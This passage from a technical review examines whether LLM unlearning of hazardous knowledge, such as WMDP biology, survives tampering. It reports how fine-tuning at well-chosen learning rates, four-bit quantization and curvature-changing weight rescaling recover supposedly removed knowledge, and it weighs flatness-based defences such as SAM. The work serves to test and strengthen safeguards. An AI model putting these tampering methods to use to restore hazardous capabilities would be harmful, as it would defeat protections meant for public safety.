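| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
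| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 7.8 |

Even a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The fine-tuning data included biology papers from WMDP's own forget set, so this experiment doesn't rule out new learning as clearly as Deeb and Roger's does. But one step on 64 short passages is unlikely to teach a model much biology. The same attacks raised the original model's accuracy by only one percentage point, although it had less room to improve.

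TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising the model's accuracy by more than 10 points. However, the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so it is weak evidence that a useful model can resist these attacks.

Prompt-only attacks made some methods look more effective than they were. The best such attack raised the RR model's accuracy from 26% to 28%, while tampering raised it to 66%. A developer who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. All these models came from one original model, so other models may behave differently.

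### Why one learning rate is not enough

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model in the time available, while one that is too high may damage the model before it relearns anything. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned nine unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates and counted the steps each needed to pass 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows averages over three runs. A dash means the model had not passed 60% after 510 steps.

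| Model | Starting accuracy | 1×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | – | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | – | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 34% | – | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | – | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | – | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
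| Gradient difference | 23% | – | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | – | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

The averages of 300 for RR and 223 for gradient difference each include at least one run that fell short of 60%.

Testing only the lowest learning rate would mostly measure how slowly training goes when each step is tiny. At that rate, seven of the nine methods seem to have worked, and TAR looks almost perfect, with an accuracy of 31% after 510 steps. At 1×10⁻⁵, however, TAR passed 60% after 66 steps, and the other eight methods took between 23 and 70. RepNoise looks far more durable than ELM at the lowest rate, but both took 30 steps at 8×10⁻⁶.

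The highest learning rate isn't always the most effective. NPO-SAM, for example, relearned fastest at 1×10⁻⁵. An attacker can try several rates and keep the best result, so each method's fastest time is a fairer summary. These times range from 20 steps for ELM to 66 for TAR, compared with 10 for the model that was never unlearned. Small differences mean little, because each run's step count appears to be a multiple of ten.

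Part of the gap between the unlearned models and the original comes from their different starting scores. The original needed to gain 12 percentage points to reach 60%, while the unlearned models needed between 26 and 40. The original also started well below the 70% that Che and colleagues measured for a similar model, so some of its improvement may have come from adapting to the test. A model whose developers had filtered hazardous text from its pretraining data took 126 steps at the highest rate, even though it started at 41%.

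Some studies still use a single learning rate. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) fine-tuned each model at 2×10⁻⁵, for 100 steps on the forget set and 250 steps on unrelated tasks. That rate would probably have revealed the weakness of all nine methods above, but a new method might withstand fine-tuning at that rate and not at another.

Results also depend on when the attack stops training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) trained for 100 passes through its hazardous-knowledge data, averaged accuracy over windows of ten passes, and reported the highest average. This scores an attack at its strongest point, even if later training makes the model worse.

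### How rounding can restore unlearned text

Knowledge can sometimes return without fine-tuning. People often quantize models, rounding their weights to a small set of values to save memory. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.0213 to 0.0217. Both numbers round to 0.02, so the edit vanishes. If this happened to every weight, the quantized model would be identical to a quantized copy of the model from before unlearning.

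Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that rounding a model's weights can restore unlearned knowledge. They tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. For the methods that tried to preserve general ability, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to four bits per weight, which allows only 16 values, that rose to 83%. Rounding to eight bits changed little. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that the gaps between allowed values are about 16 times wider with four bits than with eight.

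One example combined NPO, which trains the model to treat the forget set as a bad answer, with ordinary training on the retain set. The score measures how closely the model reproduces the books' original text.

| Model | No rounding | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

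Rounding adds no information about the books, and it did not help the retrained model reproduce them, so the text that returned must have been in the unlearned model's weights. Rounding is clearer evidence that the text was still there than fine-tuning, which could teach a model something new.

Zhang and colleagues blame how small the edits are. Developers use low learning rates for unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model, which leaves the weights close to where they started. But the rounding example above leaves out edits that rounding enlarges. If unlearning had moved the weight from 0.0248 to 0.0252, across a rounding boundary, rounding would have turned an edit of 0.0004 into one of 0.01. When weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, an edit of this size moves about 4% of them across a boundary. The average change after rounding is 4% of 0.01, or 0.0004, the same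 as before. Small edits to many weights should therefore survive rounding, with some added noise.

Yuan and Yuan (2026) start from this point in their reply, *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. They trace much of the problem to how the unlearning software stored weights during training. It used a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a training step must move a weight by more than about 0.00006 to register. Typical unlearning steps were closer to 0.00001. The software rounded each one away, so even thousands of steps in the same direction left the weight unchanged.

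Only weights below about 0.004 in size, where the gaps between representable values are narrower, could change. In the code Zhang and colleagues used, about 83% of the weights never changed. The edits were concentrated in weights near zero, which some four-bit formats round to zero or a few tiny values. Because the edits were no longer spread randomly across rounding boundaries, rounding erased many of them at once.

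To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan repeated the unlearning with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds that preserve small steps on average. After ten passes through the data, the ordinary and stochastic versions both scored 0 for reproducing the news articles. Rounding the weights to four bits then raised the ordinary version's score to 30.2, but the stochastic version's to only 0.09. Both models had forgotten far too much before the four-bit rounding, since a retrained model scores 20, so the researchers also tried stopping the unlearning early. Four-bit rounding then raised the ordinary version's score from 9.1 to 34.0 and the stochastic version's from 10.8 to 12.8.

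The same storage problem can also prevent unlearning in the first place. Training only four of the 64 layers in a 27-billion-weight Qwen model lowered the forget-set score from about 60% to 58% with ordinary rounding and to 8% with stochastic rounding.

At the same learning rate, stochastic rounding during training made the news model lose more of the knowledge it should have kept, so developers need to retune the training. Some coarse forms of rounding after training still restored part of the unlearned text. The problem also varies by subject, since unlearned cybersecurity knowledge did not return after four-bit rounding even without stochastic rounding.

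Other researchers have changed the unlearning method. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. This kept the book score at 0 after four-bit rounding in the NPO example, but with another method it cut a measure of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery in its models after four-bit rounding, but they lost some general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of 5.8 on the news articles after rounding, compared with 20.1 for a model retrained without them. Its model's avoidance of the text survives rounding, but it is stronger than the retrained model's and so doesn't meet the strict definition of unlearning.

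### Telling suppression from deletion

Fast relearning shows that an attacker can reverse the unlearning with little fine-tuning. It also shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, but only if the fine-tuning data could not have supplied it and a model without the knowledge fails the same test. The constructed example in the first section shows that a model without the knowledge may pass.

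Slow relearning is also ambiguous. The knowledge may be gone, the learning rate may be too low, the data may be the wrong kind, or the developer may have made the model harder to train. Deeb and Roger examined the last possibility with RepNoise, a method intended to resist fine-tuning. When they searched widely over learning rates and training lengths, the protected model was as accurate on held-out questions as the original after fine-tuning.

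Several papers from 2026 therefore look inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues from information theory that the last stage of a model, which turns its internal signals into words, can stop responding to a fact while earlier stages still encode it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, meaning that the model stops producing the knowledge under ordinary prompts but may still contain it. Finding a fact in the internal signals is good evidence that it was not deleted, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it was. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of RMU models recover little, although adversarial prompts can still extract the knowledge.

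Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight, they calculate how strongly the error on a piece of text responds to a small change in that weight, square the result and average it over many texts. These averages form a vector, F for the original model and F′ for the unlearned one, and the relative shift is ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖. They compare this shift on the forget set, closely related text the model should keep, and general text.

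Across 12 unlearning methods and four models, methods with similar forgetting scores produced quite different internal changes. On hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted sensitivity by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on related text and 0.2% on general text. Two other methods shifted it by only 0.03% on the forget set. RMU therefore mainly affected the forget set and related text, but the difference between those two was within the margin of error. Ataee and Triantafillou also caution that a large shift does not prove removal. A method could greatly change how the model responds to biology text and still leave the facts recoverable. Deeb and Roger, for example, recovered facts unlearned with RMU by retraining the model on other facts.

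## Does a flat loss landscape protect a behaviour from tampering?

A flat loss landscape protects a behaviour from random weight changes, but much less from changes an attacker chooses. The best-known attempt to use flatness against relearning reduced how much knowledge came back after brief fine-tuning. But in a later test that varied the learning rate, the flattened model relearned almost as quickly as the ordinary one.

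A model's loss is its error on some set of data, and the loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting that error over all possible weight settings. Training usually ends near a minimum, a low point on the surface. The minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. If the weights are in the middle of a wide flat region, the model's behaviour should survive changes to them, as a safeguard must, but this depends heavily on the direction of the change and on which loss is flat.

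### Average and worst-case flatness

Close to a minimum, a weight change δ raises the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It gives the curvature in every direction, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move that way. A change of length r in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hr².

Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss has curvature 1 along 100 directions and 0.0001 along all the others. A random change spreads almost evenly over all the directions, so its effect depends on the average curvature, which is about 0.0002. If the change has length 10, the loss rises by ½ × 0.0002 × 100 = 0.01. An attacker who makes a change of the same length along one of the 100 sharp directions raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 100 = 50, which is 5,000 times as much. Along that direction, a change of length 0.14 is enough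 to raise the loss by 0.01.

A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be very easy to alter on purpose. Extra weights can make this difference larger. For example, adding another million weights, all in directions with a curvature of 0.0001, would reduce the damage from random noise of the same length without reducing the damage from the worst change of that length.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) compares several ways researchers reduce the Hessian to a single number. The trace adds up the curvatures in all directions, so it reflects the average case. The spectral norm is the largest curvature, so it reflects the worst case. Another measure, ε-sharpness, is the largest rise in loss within a distance ε of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. In the example above, if the loss at the minimum is zero,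 the ε-sharpness at a distance of 10 is 50.

Language models show the same gap between average and worst-case flatness. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models with seven or eight billion parameters in random directions and measured general knowledge, maths, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. Larger models had wider basins. They then searched for the most damaging direction among changes of the same length. In that direction, every ability had collapsed by the shortest distance they tested.

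The flat floor of these basins partly reflects the scoring, which counts each answer as right or wrong. When the researchers instead used the probabilities that the models gave to answers, the landscape was smooth. But the contrast between random and chosen directions doesn't depend on the shape of the floor. A statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its refusals intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. In the million-weight example, almost every random direction would pass a test like this, but the 100 sharp directions would still exist.

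Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights towards those of a version its developers had fine-tuned was about as harmless as moving them in a random direction. The basin was narrower in the direction produced by training on a general instruction dataset. After ten steps of training on harmful requests, the direction in which the weights had moved was sharp for refusals but still flat for general knowledge, maths and coding.

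A direction that weakens the safeguard but leaves general ability intact suits a tamperer much better than the worst direction overall, which ruins the model. A useful measure of a safeguard's durability would therefore be how sharply the safeguard weakens in directions where general ability stays flat. Neither the average nor the largest curvature of the ordinary loss measures this.

### How small can an effective change be?

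It is sometimes possible to prove that an attacker needs a change of at least a certain size. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a minimum from two quantities. The margin γ is the lead of the model's top-scoring answer over the runner-up. The constant L is the most that the scores can change per unit of weight change. Any change that makes the model prefer a different answer must have a length of at least

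γ / (√2 · L)

For example, with a margin of 3 and L = 100, no weight change with a norm below about 0.02 can change the answer. The guarantee covers changes to any number of layers, but only for the prediction on one input. It also shrinks as L grows, so a network that is very sensitive to weight changes in even one direction gets a weak guarantee.

Evans and Tanner can often calculate exactly the smallest change to a single layer that alters a behaviour. The last layer is the simplest case. If its input signals have length ‖z‖ and the scores must change by ‖Δy‖, the smallest sufficient weight change has length ‖Δy‖ / ‖z‖. For example, signals of length 50 and a score change of 2 give a weight change of 0.04. Stronger signals make a behaviour easier to alter because the same size of weight change can move the scores further.

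The smallest change also tends to be simple. When only a few outputs need to change, its rank (the number of independent patterns in the matrix) is at most the number of inputs affected. LoRA makes low-rank changes like this, so an attacker may not need full fine-tuning to get close to the smallest change. Evans and Tanner studied hidden behaviours that compressing a model can activate, and did not test unlearning or refusals. Still, their result is an example of a real guarantee about weight changes, and it shows how local that guarantee is.

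### Flatness depends on how the weights are written

Suppose a network has two weights and the output w₁·w₂·x. It gives 6x for every input x whether its weights are (2, 3) or (20, 0.3). Moving from the first pair to the second changes the weights by a distance of 18.2, about 5 times the norm of the original weights, without changing the network's behaviour.

The two networks also differ in curvature. Suppose the correct answer is 6x and the loss is half the squared error at x = 1. Both networks then have zero loss, and their largest curvature is w₁² + w₂², which is 13 for the weights (2, 3) and about 400 for (20, 0.3). By this measure the second network is about 31 times as sharp as the first, although the two behave identically.

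Dinh and colleagues proved a general version of this result for networks built from rectifiers, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves such a network's outputs unchanged but can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. Models like Llama also contain pairs of matrices that can be rescaled against each other in this way. Flatness is also commonly defined as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, but by that definition every ordinary minimum of a rectifier network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat.

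Dinh and colleagues were criticizing the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that the same rescaling also changes the gradient, so the objection would apply equally to gradient-based training, which works. Other researchers have looked for measures that rescaling can't change, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). This is possible for the two-weight network, where the largest curvature is 72 at both settings if we measure each weight's change as a fraction of that weight.

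The way a model's weights are written affects tampering because fine-tuning starts from the weights as given. A flat region could slow down a developer who simply downloads the model and trains it, but it is much less of an obstacle to an attacker, who can rewrite the weights before training.

### Which loss has to be flat?

A model's loss landscape depends on the data used to measure it, so it can be flat for one dataset and sharp for another. If the loss on general data is flat, the model keeps its abilities when its weights change, which helps both developers and tamperers. That flatness doesn't show how durable a safeguard is. If the loss on refusals is flat, the refusals should survive small weight changes, which is mainly relevant to explaining why safety fine-tuning wears off.

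Unlearning needs an unusual kind of flatness. An unlearned model should predict the forget set badly, so the developer wants its loss there to be high and to stay high at all settings in a wide region around its weights. Its loss on all other data should stay low across a wide region too.

Because the unlearned model is not at a minimum of its forget-set loss, the slope of that loss matters as well as its curvature. A weight change in the steepest downhill direction lowers the loss fastest, but in a model with eight billion weights, a random change typically has only about one part in 90,000 of its length along that direction. If the knowledge stays hidden after random noise is added to the weights, that is therefore extremely weak evidence that it would stay hidden under fine-tuning.

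In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) turn the plateau and the valley into two explicit requirements. Within a small distance of the final weights, the retain-set loss should be low even at the worst setting, and the forget-set loss should be high even at the setting most favourable to recovering the knowledge. Their method stops trying to raise the forget-set loss once it has stayed above a chosen threshold, which limits damage to the rest of the model. They warn that robustness to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. An attacker can move the weights outside the region that the method considered.

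### Using sharpness-aware minimization for unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that favours flat regions. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to improve how models perform on new data. Each training step has four parts:

1. Find the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ in that direction.
3. Calculate the gradient at this worse setting.
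4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to the forgetting part of unlearning. They treated the temporary move in the second step as a stand-in for an attacker who changes the weights to bring the knowledge back. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λℓ_r(θ)

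The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten, whereas the prediction loss on the forget set is then high. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still works, and λ sets the balance between ℓ_f and ℓ_r. For a small ρ, the part in brackets is roughly ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖. So SAM penalises steepness, and reducing that penalty involves the Hessian.

They also tried four other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random weight changes, so it targets average flatness instead of the worst case that SAM targets. A gradient penalty adds the steepness term directly. Curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short distance. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights at several points late in training.

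The main experiment used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where a lower score after relearning is better. General knowledge is the MMLU score after unlearning.

| Method | General knowledge | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
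|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

SAM did best in all three relearning tests. After three passes through 20 examples, accuracy was 22 percentage points lower with SAM than with plain NPO, but only 5 points lower with randomized smoothing. This fits the argument that worst-case flatness matters more than average flatness. But SAM gave less protection as the attacker used more data. Its advantage over NPO fell from 13 points with 20 examples to 11 with 40 and 8 with 60. With 60 examples, the SAM model answered more than half of the questions correctly.

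All of these models had also lost a good deal of general ability. Models unlearned with RMU scored 57% on MMLU, about 15 points more than those unlearned with NPO and SAM, but SAM helped RMU very little. After an attacker retrained the model with one pass through 20 examples, accuracy was 58% with SAM and 61% without it. Fan and colleagues say this is because RMU edits only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can retrain all of them. SAM helped more when its temporary moves covered seven layers, which supports that explanation. With gradient difference, SAM cut accuracy after the same attack from 55% to 35%.

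The gains were smaller on copyrighted text. After relearning, the score for reproducing the Harry Potter books was 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 before unlearning. For news articles, the scores were 56.6 and 51.5, compared with 58.3 before unlearning, so the model regained most of its ability to reproduce the articles with both methods. Increasing ρ tenfold reduced the score for the books to 53.0 but also cut the score for retained knowledge from 35.5 to 23.9.

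More of the forgetting also survived with SAM than without it when the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with biology, whether the data was 60 examples of news stories, maths problems or film reviews. Fine-tuning on unrelated data like this is closer to what might happen by accident.

Their plots of the loss landscape are weaker evidence than these relearning results. The prediction loss on the forget set looks much smoother after SAM, while the retain-set loss looks about the same as with plain NPO. But the plots vary the weights along two random directions, so they show average flatness, and an attacker's fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

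SAM also probably doesn't work by making the model safe within a radius that the attacker never leaves. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, which is the length of the whole change across about seven billion weights. If the weights are about as large as those in Llama's layer 10, this is a relative change of about 0.00001, and the whole change is too small to set even one typical weight to zero. The first step of ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At a rate of 5×10⁻⁶, that step has a length of about 0.4, or 40 times ρ. Any benefit from SAM must therefore come from the particular weights that unlearning produces, and SAM's objective doesn't guarantee how the model behaves that far from them.

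### How the idea fared in later tests

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* supports Fan and colleagues. In its benchmark, which used only one learning rate, adding SAM to NPO improved resistance both to relearning on the forget set and to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied the approach to models that handle images as well as text, aiming to make the removal of hallucinations last.

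*Unlearning That Lasts* reports more trouble getting NPO with SAM to work, even after a small search over settings. In one model, the score on the forgotten facts was 15% after unlearning and 58% after relearning. A wider search might have found a better version, so this is weak evidence against SAM in general, but it does suggest that the method is hard to tune. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a "catastrophic collapse" in an attempt to retrain a model unlearned with SAM and NPO, which is not the same as the model resisting relearning.

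Flattening the loss on the forget set may be the wrong goal. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analysed a kind of small image network that SAM usually keeps from memorizing noise in its training images. They proved that SAM loses this advantage on the forget set when unlearning deliberately raises the error there, and overfits that set about as much as ordinary training does. SAM still helps on the retain set, which allows stronger forgetting for the same loss of accuracy.

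Their own method, Sharp MinMax, therefore divides the model's weights into two parts, training one with SAM on the retain set and making the other as sharp as possible on the forget set. In experiments with image classifiers, it removed the influence of the forget set better than existing methods, especially for images that the model had strongly memorized. This shows that flatter isn't always better for unlearning. It doesn't directly contradict Fan and colleagues, because forgetting particular images completely is a different aim from making a language model slow to relearn a subject.

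In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 unlearning methods on TOFU. With every method, fine-tuning on 20 examples from the forget set substantially restored the answers to other forget-set questions. Adding smoothing terms to NPO, based on weight perturbations, curvature or noise, did not remove the vulnerability.

They measured how much each unlearning method had suppressed the correct answers. At the point in an answer where the model was least certain, they subtracted the log-probability of the most likely wrong token from that of the correct one. This difference was strongly negative for a model trained without the forget set. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the difference was higher for the unlearned model, which means unlearning had suppressed the correct answer less than training without the forget set would have.

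One cause is that the gradient of the forget loss often becomes too small too early. Suppose, for simplicity, that the forget loss is just the probability p of the correct token, and that unlearning has reduced p to 0.001. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's score is p(1 − p), or about 0.001, so further training has almost no effect. But an attacker who fine-tunes on the correct answers uses the ordinary prediction loss, −log p, whose slope has a size of 1 − p, or about 0.999. Smoothing the developer's loss further doesn't help, because that loss is already nearly flat at the point where the attacker's loss is steep.

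NPO behaves much like the simplified loss. Some of the other methods don't, and for those Yin and colleagues have to assume part of the explanation. Their remedy adds a term that keeps changing the weights after the correct token has become unlikely. Across their tests, it reduced the average overlap after relearning between the model's answers and the forgotten ones from 0.41 to 0.18. The main drawback was worse performance on the retained material.

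The learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues is a more direct test of whether SAM slows an attacker. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, the SAM version of NPO took an average of 73 steps to pass 60% on WMDP's biology questions, and the plain version took 66. Both averages had a standard deviation of 11 steps over three runs, so the difference could easily be chance. With the best rate for each version, the SAM version took only three steps longer.

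The SAM version looked better than the plain version at the highest and lowest learning rates, which an attacker would avoid. At the highest rate, its lead of 17 steps was smaller than the plain version's standard deviation of 25 steps. At the lowest, the SAM version ended at 46% accuracy and the plain version at 51%.

Both results may be right. Fan and colleagues fixed the amount of fine-tuning and measured accuracy, while Rosati and colleagues counted the steps to a fixed accuracy on a different model. SAM could slow early relearning, when the attacker has very few examples, without adding much to the total number of steps. A short delay would help somewhat against accidental relearning, since a developer might fine-tune only briefly on loosely related data. But three extra steps at the best learning rate would barely hinder an attacker.

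### Do flat regions make retraining easier?

Flatness could also help the attacker, because it permits a higher learning rate. Gradient descent in a direction with curvature h multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, where η is the learning rate. If η is greater than 2/h, each step overshoots by more than the last and training breaks down. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate. If a developer divides every curvature by 100, an attacker can multiply the learning rate by 100 and finish in the same number of steps. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues think flattening the landscape alone is unlikely to prevent retraining.

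However, this argument assumes that the landscape becomes flatter in every direction. Uneven flatness could slow relearning a great deal. For example, if the direction that restores the knowledge has a curvature of 0.0001 while some other directions still have a curvature of 1, the learning rate has to stay below 2. At a rate of 1, each step covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance in the flat direction, so covering half the original distance takes about 6,900 steps.

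Rosati and colleagues suspect that several existing defences, including NPO, work roughly like this when they work. The overall scale of the defended models' weight matrices was close to the original's, so the defences had not made training harder everywhere. When NPO, gradient difference and RepNoise did resist relearning, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing, as expected in a flat region. The researchers say this explanation best fits their measurements, but do not claim to have proved it.

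The protection was easy to remove because, as the two-weight network illustrates, curvature can change while the function stays the same. Rosati and colleagues rewrote some of the NPO-SAM model's weights to increase the curvature without changing its outputs. The model then passed 60% after an average of 70 steps, under conditions where it had previously failed to reach 60% within 510. Plain NPO took an average of 73 steps after the same treatment. Training algorithms that estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it also overcame many of the defences, in some cases faster than the standard algorithm. A developer who is fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose has little reason to rewrite its weights first, so flatness may still prevent fine-tuning from undoing some safeguards by accident, even where it would not stop a deliberate attack.

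## Does moving the weights further from the original make forgetting last?

Moving the weights further makes forgetting last only if the move destroys what the model had stored and later training doesn't easily rebuild it. Researchers have made forgetting last much longer in image classifiers and small language models by damaging the whole network and then repairing only the abilities they wanted to keep. This damage moves the weights a long way, but other changes of the same size remove nothing. For language models, distance from the original weights is a poor predictor of how fast an unlearned model relearns.

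### The original model is one edit away

Suppose unlearning changes a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. Subtracting Δ restores θ₀ and all its knowledge, so a fully capable model always lies at distance ‖Δ‖ from the released one. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, the capable model is close by.

Most unlearning methods make small edits. Chen and colleagues applied four common methods to Llama-3.2-1B, which has just over a billion weights, and the weight changes had lengths between 0.57 and 0.88. If the weights are of typical size, that is a relative change of about 0.001 to 0.002. Random noise would have to be more than ten times as long to measurably harm the model, so an attacker could miss the original weights, θ₀, by a wide margin and still have a working model.

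This argument shows that a capable model exists, but not that an attacker can find it. An attacker without θ₀ doesn't know Δ, and one who had θ₀ wouldn't need to tamper. Guessing won't work, because a random step would have almost no component in the right direction. Fine-tuning works because the right data provides a gradient to follow toward a capable model, which need not be θ₀.

A large Δ doesn't guarantee lasting forgetting either, because its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest model with the knowledge. A developer who moves ten times as far from θ₀ raises that limit, but another capable model may be much closer. In an extreme case, the developer could reorder the units within every layer, which would move the weights a long way without changing the model's behaviour. The number and arrangement of other capable models therefore matter too.

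### Low-loss paths between networks

Training the same kind of network twice from different random starts produces two networks that are about equally accurate but whose weights are far apart. In 2018, two groups independently found that such networks can be connected by a path through weight space along which the loss stays low, which is called mode connectivity. Before that, researchers usually pictured each network at the bottom of its own valley in the loss landscape.

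Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, first tested the straight line between two networks' weights, (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂, which is a plain average at t = 0.5. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, small images in ten classes, the error in the middle of the line reached 90%, no better than guessing. For two more modern designs, it reached 80% and 66%.

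A path with a single bend avoided the problem. To place the bend, the researchers repeatedly picked a random point on the path, calculated the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce the loss. Along the finished path, training loss and test error hardly changed.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a technique from molecular physics to find paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of networks between two trained ones, moved each link to lower loss at right angles to the chain, and added more networks where the loss was still high. The loss was almost flat along the resulting paths, although the test error rose slightly. The networks at the ends were clearly different, since the sets of images they got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. The researchers concluded that good weight settings are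 best seen as one connected region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found that these regions are volumes with many dimensions, rather than just thin paths, and can join many independently trained networks.

Rescaling can't explain the paths. Garipov and colleagues found that combining the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network 40% of the way along was as accurate as combining the predictions of the two end networks. Two rescaled copies of one network would make identical predictions, so combining them wouldn't improve accuracy.

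Straight lines are a stricter test. *BUMP* (2026) defines the barrier between models A and B, following Frankle and colleagues (2020), as

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. If the two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and the worst mixture has a loss of 5.1, the barrier is 3.0. When the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this usually happens in one of two situations: the models shared the early part of their training, or someone has rearranged the weights of one model to match the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023), for example, removed the barrier between two image networks by reordering the units of one of them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea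 to language models, whose weights also allow rotations and other continuous rearrangements.

A barrier may therefore reflect only the order in which a network's units are stored. The absence of a barrier is more informative, because Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that linearly connected networks tend to rely on the same internal mechanisms. An unlearned model shares all of the original's training, so a barrier-free line between them would be unsurprising, but it would suggest that the unlearned model still works much as the original did.

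### Does a path help the attacker?

A low-loss path may exist and still be hard for training to find. Both groups in 2018 started with the networks at both ends and searched for a route between them, whereas an attacker with an unlearned model has only one end. Even with both ends, Draxler and colleagues used about as much computing power to find one path as to train the network once.

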